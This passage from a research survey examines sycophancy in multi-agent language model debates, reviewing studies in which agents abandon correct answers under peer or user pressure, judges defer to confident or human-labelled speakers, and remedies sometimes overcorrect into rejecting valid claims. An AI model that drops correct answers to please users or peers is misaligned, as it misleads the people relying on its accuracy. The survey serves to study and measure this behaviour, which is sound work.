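| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

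Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on CommonsenseQA and of seven on MMLU. GSM8K was the only test on which more groups improved than declined. The group of two Llamas and one Mistral lost seven or eight points on every test, even though most of its agents were the stronger model. Groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini lost about two points at most, which could be due to chance because most of these figures have a standard error of one to three points.

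The losses on CommonsenseQA should be read with some caution. One sample question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent that switches from one of these to another may have given up the official answer, but that answer isn't clearly better than the new one. This is less of a problem on MMLU, where most questions have a more definite answer.

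Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents' answers and found that they changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it, and some that kept it through the first round of debate gave it up in the second. This looks like social pressure, but the difficulty of the questions may explain part of it. When only one of three agents has the right answer, the question is probably hard, and that agent may have been unsure from the start. The rates also varied a lot between models. On GSM8K, Llama abandoned correct answers far more often than either GPT-4o-mini or Mistral, even though Mistral was the weakest of the three.

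If agents agree for the sake of agreeing, an incentive to be correct might stop them. Political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for correct answers. Wynn and colleagues therefore told their agents that each correct answer earned a fixed payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. Harmful flips did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. But this result is weak evidence about why agents switch, because an agent that is trying to be correct has good reason to adopt its peers' answer if it believes they are right.

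### Agreement for its own sake

A harmful flip is sycophantic only if the agent put agreement ahead of accuracy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes inter-agent sycophancy in debaters and judges. A sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to fit in when others disagree, and a sycophantic judge repeats whichever one sounds polished or confident instead of assessing the debaters' answers. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly stated a true answer, another argued emotionally for a false one, and the judge often chose the false one.

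Yao and colleagues use three measures. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of questions that end without every agent being right, counting only questions on which the agents start out disagreeing and at least one of them is right. The negative agreement rate is how often a given agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. For the sycophancy score, another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the conversation and rates from 0 to 100 how far an agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself.

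Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B in five-round debates. When two copies of Qwen disagreed on an MMLU-Pro question and one was right, the debate failed to bring both to the right answer 63% of the time. With three copies, the failure rate was 32%. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups resist sycophancy better, but larger groups also start from better positions, because three agents can disagree when two are already right, while at most one of two disagreeing agents can be. The failure rate also includes debates in which the agents simply keep disagreeing, which is not really sycophancy.

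Adding a judge to two Qwen debaters cut the collapse rate on CommonsenseQA from 82% to 41%. Part of that drop is automatic because the judge has to pick one answer, which ends the disagreement. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7%, compared with 85.5% for a single agent.

Debaters with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges, the correlation between the score and wrong decisions was 0.64. The debater correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because GPT-5-mini, which scored sycophancy, was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that abandons a correct answer for a peer's wrong one will tend to score high on both measures, whatever its reason.

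To test cause and effect, Yao and colleagues used eight system prompts to vary how agreeable the agents were. They told level 1 agents ("troublemakers") to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, and level 8 agents ("peacemakers") that their main goal was to please the others, even at the expense of accuracy. They then compared debates across different combinations of levels.

Groups in which every agent was prompted to be highly agreeable generally did worst. On CommonsenseQA, pairs of Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, depending on how agreeable each agent was prompted to be, compared with 83.6% without these prompts. Pairs of one Qwen and one Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without the prompts. Agreeableness levels mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations were up to 5.9 points apart.

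Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, and such a mix did best in a three-agent test on CommonsenseQA. But in the Qwen and Llama pairs, two troublemakers did best on the same questions. The best of 81 combinations will look good partly by luck, so gains of about a point are weak evidence for any particular mix. The judge's level of sycophancy made little difference, possibly because the judge had to side with one of the debaters and so couldn't please both when they disagreed.

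### Debating compared with revising alone

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may be responding to its peers' answers, to the chance to reconsider, or to the much longer prompt. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these effects in *The Cost of Consensus*. In each team, ten copies of one model answered, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent saw its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning.

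In one control, each agent worked alone and received the same request to reconsider its answer as in debate. Any difference between this control and debate must come from the peers' messages. In the other control, agents received reasoning their peers had written about unrelated problems. This kept the prompt long but removed anything relevant to the question, so it tested whether agents benefit from what their peers write about the problem or are merely affected by extra text.

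The researchers tested the teams on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and on MMLU-Hard, their selection of questions from five difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All columns except "One answer" show the vote of ten agents after two revisions.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
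| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could easily be due to chance. It also used less than half as many tokens. Qwen even did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the problem it was solving. But the unrelated reasoning was coherent, so on GSM-Hard it may have reminded agents of useful arithmetic steps.

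With Qwen, self-correction's lead over debate on MMLU-Hard depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the agents write their answers. At a temperature of 0.4, self-correction scored 66.7% and debate 60.7%. At 0.7, they scored 60.0% and 61.7%, a difference that chance could explain. On GSM-Hard, where Qwen was tested on ten times as many questions, self-correction stayed one or two points ahead at both temperatures.

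Much of Qwen's loss came from the vote. At the end of the MMLU-Hard test, individual answers were only 2.3 points less accurate under debate than under self-correction (59.9% versus 62.2%), but voting added 0.8 points to debate and 4.5 to self-correction. On GSM-Hard, the debaters were individually more accurate than the agents that worked alone (56.1% versus 54.0%) but less accurate after voting (58.8% versus 61.0%). Talking had made the debaters' mistakes more alike, so voting corrected fewer of them.

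The flip rates show why the debaters' accuracy stalled. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents lost 12.9% of their correct answers after reading their peers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. These rates balance when

18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9) ≈ 59%

of answers are right, which is very close to the 59.9% that the debaters reached. Further rounds at the same rates would not have raised it.

Agents also lose correct answers when they revise alone. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents lost 6.9% of their correct answers in debate and 6.2% when revising alone. So most of the losses in debate would probably have happened without any peers, and attributing all of them to sycophancy will overestimate it considerably.

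Much of Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard seems to come from the model's difficulty with long prompts, whatever they contain. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this contextual fragility to distinguish it from conformity. Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers in debate, but they did not converge on a shared mistake. Average agreement within a team was 42%, compared with 55% among agents that worked alone. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 31.3% when the prompt included unrelated reasoning, and to 20.7% when it included relevant messages.

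They also report that Qwen agents adopted the most common peer answer 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard, a behavior they call modal sycophancy. This figure appears to include agents that already had that answer. Before any discussion, an average of 87% of a team's agents agreed on the most common answer, so most agents could be counted as sycophantic without changing their answers.

### Does preference training cause it?

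A common explanation is that models may learn to agree with people during RLHF and then extend that habit to other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna favour this explanation, while Wynn and colleagues mention it only as a possibility. Neither study compared models with and without RLHF.

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further using methods that include RLHF. They selected questions that each model answered correctly with high confidence when asked alone, then added scripted messages from three other models that all defended the same wrong answer. The prompt usually ended with the words "The correct answer is (", so the model had to name an option immediately. They inferred its choice from its internal state.

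In ten of 12 comparisons, covering four model families and three ways of presenting the peers' messages, the base model gave in at least as often as the instruction-tuned one. With one of these presentations, the base version of Qwen gave in on 92% of questions and the tuned version on 38%. RLHF can't be the origin of the problem in these models, because they had it before RLHF began.

The comparison between base and tuned models does not rule out RLHF making the problem worse in some cases. Both exceptions came from Mistral, whose tuned version gave in to named peers on 87% of the questions it could answer correctly, compared with 58% for the base version. Instruction tuning also includes training on example responses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of those examples. The models also responded only once to a script, whereas agents in a real debate explain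 their reasoning over several rounds.

A base model isn't trained to please anyone, but it can still give in because it continues text in a plausible way. If a document contains three arguments for "right action" and a statement that everyone agrees, "right action" is a plausible continuation. Another of the researchers' findings fits this explanation. The tuned Llama model gave in on 76% of questions when the peers' messages came from the user, and on 98% when the researchers put the same messages where the model's own earlier replies normally appear. It gave in on 44% when a user insisted without any messages from peers.

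The number of peers who agree affects how often an agent gives in. With four peers, the tuned Llama gave in on 80% of questions when all four were wrong, but on only 13% when one of them argued for the right answer. When peers were anonymous, adding a sentence saying that all three agreed raised the rate from 36% to 81%. The quality of the arguments also mattered. Llama gave in to named peers on 76% of questions when their reasoning was persuasive, and on 30% when it was deliberately nonsensical. These tests avoid the problem with question difficulty in the work of Wynn and colleagues, because Llama faced the same questions each time.

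#### Where the answer changes inside the model

Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the change with a technique called activation patching. Llama 3.1 8B processes text through 32 layers. Between layers, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer adds a value to each number in the list. The hidden state at the end of the text determines the answer.

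For the Kant question, the researchers run the model once without the peers' messages and once with them. They copy the hidden state from one layer of the run without messages, at the position where the model is about to answer, and paste it over the state at the same layer and position in the run with messages. The later layers continue from the copied state but can still use the peers' messages. If the model still answers "right action", the messages must change the answer after that layer. If it returns to "a good will", they had already changed the answer by that layer.

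Across 400 questions, the peers' messages lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.76. Pasting at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of this loss. It recovered 0.29 at layer 14, 0.67 at layer 16, and about 97% of the loss from layer 18 onwards. So the answer changes mainly between layers 14 and 18, roughly the middle of the model. Mistral showed the same pattern at the same layers.

Nearly all the effect came through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from elsewhere in the text. So the peers' messages don't only affect the final choice of words after the model has settled on the right answer. But this doesn't show that the model is deferring to them, because an agent that weighed its peers' evidence sensibly would also have to read their messages at some layer.

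To find out what the messages had changed, Kumarappan and Mujoo broke the hidden state down into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content, and reset the 100 most affected ones to their normal values. The probability of the peers' wrong answer fell by 22 points. Resetting only the features that the messages had strengthened did almost nothing, so they conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning instead of activating a separate mechanism for agreement. But the 100 features can't be the whole explanation, because resetting them raised the probability of the right answer by less than four points, and most of the difference went to other wrong answers.

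#### Convergence without sycophancy

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied groups with no correct answer to find. Three agents chatted without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The researchers represented the meaning of every ten rounds as numbers and measured how far the conversation moved from its start. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning soon stopped drifting further from the start. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length, covered a wider range.

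They then tried to make the agents less sycophantic with activation steering, which shifts a model's hidden states, while it runs, along a direction associated with some behaviour. Neither weakening the direction for sycophancy nor using versions of the models with weaker safety training reliably restored the variety of the conversation. A single model that kept responding to its own text levelled off in much the same way.

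These results make it unlikely that sycophancy is the only reason groups converge, and the single-model test shows that a conversation can narrow without any other agent. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps reading its own output reinforces the ideas that already dominate it. However, the steering may have removed only part of the sycophancy. The study also measured variety of meaning, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many correct answers agents lose through sycophancy.

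### When an agent should change its answer

Some harmful flips are reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. One agent answers X and the other two answer Y. If the first agent treats all three answers as equally reliable, its own vote for X cancels one vote for Y, and the remaining vote leaves a 70% chance that Y is right. Over 100 such disagreements, an agent that always switches makes on average 70 helpful flips and 30 harmful ones. An agent that never switches avoids the harmful flips but is right only 30 times.

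Even a confident agent may have good reason to defer to unanimous peers. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of its answer to a question with four options, and three peers all choose the same other option. If each peer is right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they choose each wrong option equally often, then the peers' answer is about 85% likely to be right, because three independent agents would very rarely make the same mistake. But if the peers are copies that always make the same mistakes, their three answers count as one, so the probability falls to about 11% and the agent should keep its own answer.

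Llama's behaviour in the experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo is therefore less foolish than the 76% rate makes it look. Nothing in its input showed that the researchers had chosen the wrong answer and told the peers to defend it. But when copies of one model debate, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, so an agent should switch only when given a better argument.

How accurate the other agents are matters too. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini was right 83% of the time and Mistral 34%. If two Mistral agents agree on one of four options and GPT-4o-mini picks another, GPT-4o-mini is still about 76% likely to be right and the Mistral agents only about 13%, on the same assumptions about mistakes. GPT-4o-mini should therefore keep its answer. Yet the group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents lost seven points on MMLU after debating, but the prompt, which Wynn and colleagues took from Du and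 colleagues, gave GPT-4o-mini no record of how accurate the others were.

Agents can't fill this gap by looking at their peers' stated confidence. In the first round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's test on GSM-Hard, Qwen gave 82% of its answers a confidence of 100 out of 100. Its confidence averaged 99.1 for correct answers and 97.6 for wrong ones.

Following the majority may be sensible for a single agent, but it can't make the group better than a vote, because a vote already picks the majority's answer. It wouldn't help if agents never changed their minds either, because they couldn't learn from the one that got the question right. This is why Yao and colleagues don't treat agreeableness as purely a fault.

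Changing an answer without new evidence is a clearer sign of a fault. Llama gave up its answers more often when the same messages appeared where its own replies normally go, although this added no evidence.

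## Is a group of agents more willing to correct a mistaken user?

In the debates described so far, agents disagreed with one another, but no user took a side. A group might handle a user's mistake better than a single model, because any agent that notices the mistake can point it out. But it might also handle it worse, because each agent that sides with the user makes the wrong answer look better supported to the others.

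### Six agents and a user who is always wrong

Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Too Polite to Disagree*, using a group of six openly available Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from five MMLU subjects, including professional law and elementary mathematics. In each prompt, a user presented a multiple-choice question, claimed that a randomly chosen wrong option was right, and asked whether this was factually correct. The agents could reply only "correct" or "incorrect".

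Each agent first answered alone. It then saw the user's claim again, along with the latest one-word answers from its five peers, and gave a new answer. The discussion lasted five rounds, and the majority's final answer counted as the group's. The prompt allowed agents to keep their previous answer but never included it. An agent that had rejected the user's claim could therefore face five peers who accepted it, with no reminder that it had disagreed.

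Accuracy fell during these discussions. The researchers then told each agent how much its peers tended to give in to users, using labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". They based the labels on stance-change sycophancy and two related scores, measured beforehand by asking each model alone. With the labels, accuracy rose during the discussion, and the majority's final answers were 10.5 points more accurate than without them. On 15 further subjects, the gain was 14 points.

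The labels may have helped agents decide which peers to trust, but they may also have hinted that the user was wrong. According to the prompt, more sycophantic peers had been more likely in the past to "validate the user's incorrect stance". An agent could easily infer from this that the present user was wrong too. Kasprova and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two effects. They assigned the labels at random, which kept the hint but removed the information about the peers. Another control ranked the models by accuracy instead of sycophancy.

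The real sycophancy rankings did better than both controls. The researchers plot the controls' results without giving the figures, and describe them as mixed, with accuracy falling for some models in some subjects. Random labels also generally reduced sycophancy, though by less than the real rankings, so some of the 10.5 points probably came from the wording of the prompt.

If the agents used the labels to decide whom to trust, the more resistant models should have gained influence. Kasprova and colleagues counted how often an agent switched to an answer that a particular peer had just given. Qwen 32B almost never sided with the user when asked alone, yet by their figures its average share of influence was about 20% both with and without labels, the same as if all five peers were equally influential. Qwen 14B was the most inclined to agree with users when alone, but its share rose slightly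 with labels, from about 18% to 19%. Llama 8B's share fell the most, from 20% to 15%. The measure is crude because there were only two possible answers, so a single switch often matched several peers at once. Still, it offers little evidence that agents shifted their trust to the most resistant model.

A more basic limitation of the design is that the user is wrong every time, so an agent that always objects would score 100%. If real users were right in 70 of 100 cases, that agent would be right in only 30.

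Even a slight increase in unwarranted objections could cancel the benefit of the labels. Suppose that in the same 100 cases, the labels lead the group to reject 10.5% more of the 30 wrong claims, which adds about three correct verdicts. If they also lead it to reject 4.5% more of the 70 right claims, it loses about as many. Kasprova and colleagues note that lower sycophancy went along with higher accuracy, but this is almost automatic when rejecting the user's claim is always the right answer.

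The paper presents it as an advantage that its sycophancy scores can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. This would be a drawback if the user were sometimes right. For example, if a model thinks that 51 is prime and then agrees with a user who says it isn't, its stance-change score goes up even though it has accepted a valid correction.

The agents also couldn't give one another reasons. An agent that knew 51 was 3 times 17 could send its peers only the word "incorrect", so the experiment can't show whether a group would do better if its members could explain the user's mistake to each other.

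### Pressure and revision without peers

Kasprova and colleagues did not include a control in which each agent answered repeatedly without seeing its peers, so some of the decline in accuracy might have happened anyway. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) measured how repeated questioning affects single models. "Scaffolding" refers to the feedback and revision steps that developers build around a model. No model in the study saw another model's answer.

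Six models, including GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half were fake. Each model judged every review under four conditions, for a total of 4,800 judgments. The table gives the six models' average accuracy in per cent.

| What followed the first answer | Accuracy | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4 | – |
| "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." | 58.6 | −1.8 |
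| The model listed reasons for and against, then answered again | 56.9 | −3.5 |
| The user said the model was wrong and claimed the opposite | 54.2 | −6.3 |

Another turn with a neutral question lowered the score by 1.8 points, and a contradiction lowered it by 4.4 points more than the neutral question did. Self-revision lowered the score by 3.5 points even though the user expressed no opinion.

The user in the last condition contradicted every answer, so the user was right whenever the model was wrong, about 40% of the time. But the objection contained no information, because the user would have objected to either answer. A model that ignored it would have stayed at about 60% accuracy. The models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. These rates imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the accuracy figures show a drop of 6.3, so the size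 of the effect is uncertain. The direction is clearer, because all six models became less accurate.

Accuracy on fake reviews fell from 51% to 33%, but accuracy on genuine reviews rose from 70% to 75%. Deference to the user can't fully explain these results. If the models had given in equally often whether the user called a review genuine or fake, accuracy on genuine reviews would have fallen too, because the models would have abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. They seem to have given in more readily when the user called a review genuine.

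### Keeping the judge blind

Another approach is to hide whose view is whose from the agent that decides. *Durable Evaluation Framework* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a form of this called blind arbitration. Two models receive prompts that commit them to opposing ways of evaluating a question. Each writes a single argument without reading the other's, so neither can talk the other out of a correct answer. A third model then weighs the two arguments after identifying information has been removed.

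Ryan tested this on 200 questions from SycophancyEval, a set designed to provoke sycophancy. A single model answered 37 correctly, a simpler baseline that used instructed opposition answered 58, and one version of blind arbitration answered 97. These differences are too large to put down to chance, though the best of the three still got more than half of the questions wrong.

Another version, which set a defender of the consensus against a dissenter, got 106 right, but Ryan treats this result only as a check on the design. The benchmark's answer favoured the dissenter on every question, so a judge could do well by always picking the same side, as it could when the user is always wrong.

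Part of the benefit may come from how the disagreement is presented to the judge, and that part may not require several agents. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi had a model answer a question and then showed it a competing answer. The competing answer appeared either as a user's rebuttal in the same conversation or beside the original answer in a single prompt, where the model chose the more accurate one. Models were more likely to endorse the competing answer when it came as a rebuttal. To show that opposed agents add anything, a researcher would need to compare blind arbitration with one model that writes both arguments and then judges them in a fresh conversation.

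*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies blinding to personal disputes. A model reads both sides of a dispute, and the user asks, "would you side with me or with them?" Some prompts add an instruction to ignore which side is the user's. In the blinded condition, the two people appear only as letters, so the prompt doesn't reveal which one is asking. The blinded model thus acts as a second adviser that can't tailor its answer to the user, but a single adviser makes the decision without group discussion.

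Newer models may have less to gain from blind arbitration on questions like Ryan's. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used SycophancyEval to test whether four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-nano, repeated a user's opinion, withdrew an answer after pushback or accepted a false premise. No model did any of these in more than 6.7% of responses, and most of the rates were zero. The benchmark was too easy to show whether the paper's own remedy worked. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the responses, including its own, but the other three models' rates were similarly low.

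### How the speaker changes the verdict

A model judging a claim may treat it differently when the claim is attributed to a speaker, even if that speaker isn't the user. *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details online. GPT-4o-mini rejected the statement that the right response when a friend is being doxxed is "Just block and ignore him". When a speaker in a short dialogue gave the same advice, and the researchers asked whether the speaker was correct, the model agreed.

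They tested four models on over 3,000 items, mostly questions with both a right and a wrong answer. Each model judged each answer once as a statement and once as a speaker's words. They then calculated a deference score:

(change in accuracy on correct claims) − (change in accuracy on wrong claims),

where each change is the accuracy with a speaker minus the accuracy without one. The score is positive if the model agrees more with speakers than with bare statements, and negative if it agrees less. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

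| Model | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Deference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.5 | −5.5 | +9.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +13.7 | −15.7 | +29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +15.8 | −18.0 | +33.8 |

Qwen's average accuracy changed by only about one point because the gain on correct claims nearly offset the loss on wrong ones. A test with only wrong speakers, like Kasprova and colleagues' test, would have shown just the 18-point loss. Making Qwen generally more disagreeable might reduce that loss, but it would also reduce the 15.8-point gain.

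GPT-4o's average combines very different scores across subjects. It scored −53 on graduate-level science questions, meaning it judged speakers much more harshly than statements, and +58 on personal conflicts.

The conflicts came from 280 posts on Reddit's "Am I Overreacting" forum, where people share a conversation and ask whether their reaction was reasonable. The models judged whether the other person in the conversation was overreacting, with the claim presented once as a bare statement and once as the poster's opinion. All four models had their highest deference scores on these posts, from +31 for GPT-4o-mini to +86 for Gemma. However, the answer key is questionable because the researchers took the most upvoted reply about the poster and assumed that the opposite was true of the other person, although both people can overreact.

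Rabbani and colleagues also changed the speaker's label while keeping the words the same. With neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini scored 28 for deference on questions about common misconceptions. Calling the speaker "User" raised the score by 1.5 points, while calling the speaker "LLM" lowered it by 16.2. Changing the speaker's apparent gender or ethnicity moved it by about five points at most. The researchers suggest that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with an AI.

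The same habit could make it harder for a group to correct a user. An agent hears the mistake from a person and the correction from another model, so if it gives less credit to models, it will be less inclined to accept the correction. This is only an inference, because Rabbani and colleagues tested single judges that did not talk to other agents. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) also found that attribution matters on moral dilemmas. It attributed the same view to the model itself, the user or another AI, and the effect of attributing it to the user fell between the other two.

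### Overcorrection

An attempt to reduce sycophancy overcorrects when it makes a model reject correct claims. None of these studies reports how a group of agents treats a user who is sometimes right, and none tests a group on personal advice, so it is unclear whether sycophancy labels or blind arbitration would make a group too quick to object. Experiments on single models show that this is a real risk.

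Rabbani and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. Instructing the model to be honest cut its deference score on nine sets of questions from 33.8 to 10.4 but did not improve its accuracy. On three of the sets, the model overcorrected, becoming harder on speakers than on statements. Calling the speakers AI agents reduced the score only to 23.5, but the model overcorrected on just one set, and mildly.

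Training Qwen on examples of consistent judgments had a larger effect. Its accuracy with speakers rose from 59% to 81%, and its deference score fell to 9.7, although it also overcorrected on three sets, becoming too skeptical. But after training, it tended to agree with everyone in the Reddit conflicts, which were not part of its training.

The usual benchmarks can hide overcorrection, because many of them count changes of answer without checking whether they were justified. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases when three older models were challenged on mathematics and medical questions. That total includes changes towards the right answer, which the paper reports separately from harmful ones. *FIGS* (2026) found that 9 of 40 responses flagged as sycophantic by the SycEval method were valid corrections. On another benchmark, which tests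 whether a model holds its position through five rounds of pushback, 14 of 25 changes were correct updates in scenarios where the user had given the model good reason to reconsider. A developer who chose agents by these scores could end up with ones that ignore good objections.

According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), earlier work on the Belief-R benchmark found that models open to genuine evidence also risk abandoning sound conclusions. Mohsin (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, therefore separates two faults: giving up a correct answer under social pressure, and ignoring the evidence in the prompt. A single overall reward can't distinguish them, so Mohsin trains models with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence. The training data pair each question with different levels of authority and with evidence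 pointing in opposite directions, so a model can't succeed by always agreeing or always objecting.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when a prompt's wording favoured a claim rather than opposed it. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite brought the shift close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence. This second approach needs only one model, so a fair test of a group should compare the group with a single model prompted this way.

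## Which ways of organising the exchange make it more accurate?

The neutrality result showed that identical agents that only count one another's answers gain nothing from debate on average. Researchers have therefore looked for changes to the procedure that make right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. They have varied which models take part, what the agents see, when they talk and how the group settles on an answer.

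### Different models instead of copies

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which harm a group's accuracy more than mistakes spread across different answers. Suppose five agents vote on a four-option question and two choose the right answer. If the other three each pick a wrong option at random, any two of them agree a third of the time, and the right answer wins 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. But if one wrong option is popular enough that any two wrong agents agree 60% of the time, and the other two wrong options are equally popular, the right answer wins only 32% of the time.

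Even different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to four-option MMLU questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

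Choosing models from different companies makes a fairly small difference to how often they make the same mistakes. When two models both got a question wrong, those from the same company gave the same answer more often, by 2 points on Helm and 7 points on the other leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture was associated with another 8. Closely related models can agree much more often. Two Llama models, one of which also reads images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. So a mixed group probably makes more varied mistakes than a group of copies, but its mistakes are far from independent.

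More accurate models also share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two Helm models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Mixing models may therefore help less as models improve.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) traces some of these shared mistakes to flaws in the MMLU-Pro test. It found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others.

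Agreement on joint errors also leaves out how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models are both wrong on 20 questions and give the same wrong answer on 12 of them. If exactly one model is wrong on another 20 questions, the measure is 12/40, or 30%. If exactly one is wrong on another 100, it is 12/120, or 10%, and discussion has far more chances to correct an error because one model is right on 100 of those 120 questions.

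*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) urges developers to "embrace model heterogeneity" by mixing different models. Some of the debate designs it covers instead give the agents different roles, such as critic and scientist. Roles can change how a model approaches a question, but they can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

Mixing models can also lower accuracy when some are much weaker than others. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) combined Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on MATH500. The mixed groups usually scored near the harmonic mean of their members' accuracies, below Qwen's accuracy alone. (Members with accuracies of 80%, 50% and 50% have a harmonic mean of 57%.) Qwen could already solve most of the problems the others could, so they had few correct answers to add, and a vote among Qwen's own answers was more accurate.

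### Hidden identities

An agent may weigh an answer by who wrote it. Choi, Zhu and Li, who also proved the neutrality result, studied this in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025). They used groups of five copies of a model, in which each agent saw its own last answer and that of one peer. When the two answers differed, they measured how often the agent adopted the peer's answer, which they call conformity, and how often it kept its own, which they call obstinacy. Conformity usually refers to following a majority, but here there was only one peer to follow. In most combinations of the four models and three question sets, agents adopted the peer's answer more often than they kept their own, though Mistral 7B did the opposite on GSM8K.

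An agent that already doubted its answer may have good reason to switch. To separate doubt from deference, Choi and colleagues return to the model in which an agent holds a weight for each possible answer. After a disagreement, the agent adds one amount to its own answer and another, possibly different, amount to the peer's. The adoption rate minus the keeping rate is then

[(prior weight on peer's answer − prior weight on own) + (amount added to peer's − amount added to own)] / new total weight.

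The first difference reflects what the agent already believed, and the second only who gave each answer. An agent might start with a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on the peer's. If it adds 1 to each, it keeps its answer with probability 7/12, or 58%. If it instead adds 5 to the peer's answer and 1 to its own, it switches with probability 9/16, or 56%, though the peer has given no better argument.

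Their remedy is to remove the labels that tell an agent which answer is its own. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, this reduced the gap between the two rates on MMLU from 0.608 to 0.024. If the agent always chose one of the two answers, it followed its peer in about 80% of disagreements with the labels and about 51% without them. For an agent that tends to keep its own answers, as Mistral did on GSM8K, the theory predicts that removing the labels will make it switch more often.

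This is good evidence that anonymity reduces inter-agent sycophancy but little evidence about accuracy, because an agent that chose by tossing a coin would also have a gap of zero. In their model, deferring to peers doesn't lower the average accuracy of identical copies, since the peer's answer is as likely to be right as the agent's own. When agents differ in reliability, hiding their identities also removes information that could help, whereas giving them sycophancy rankings adds information.

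### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

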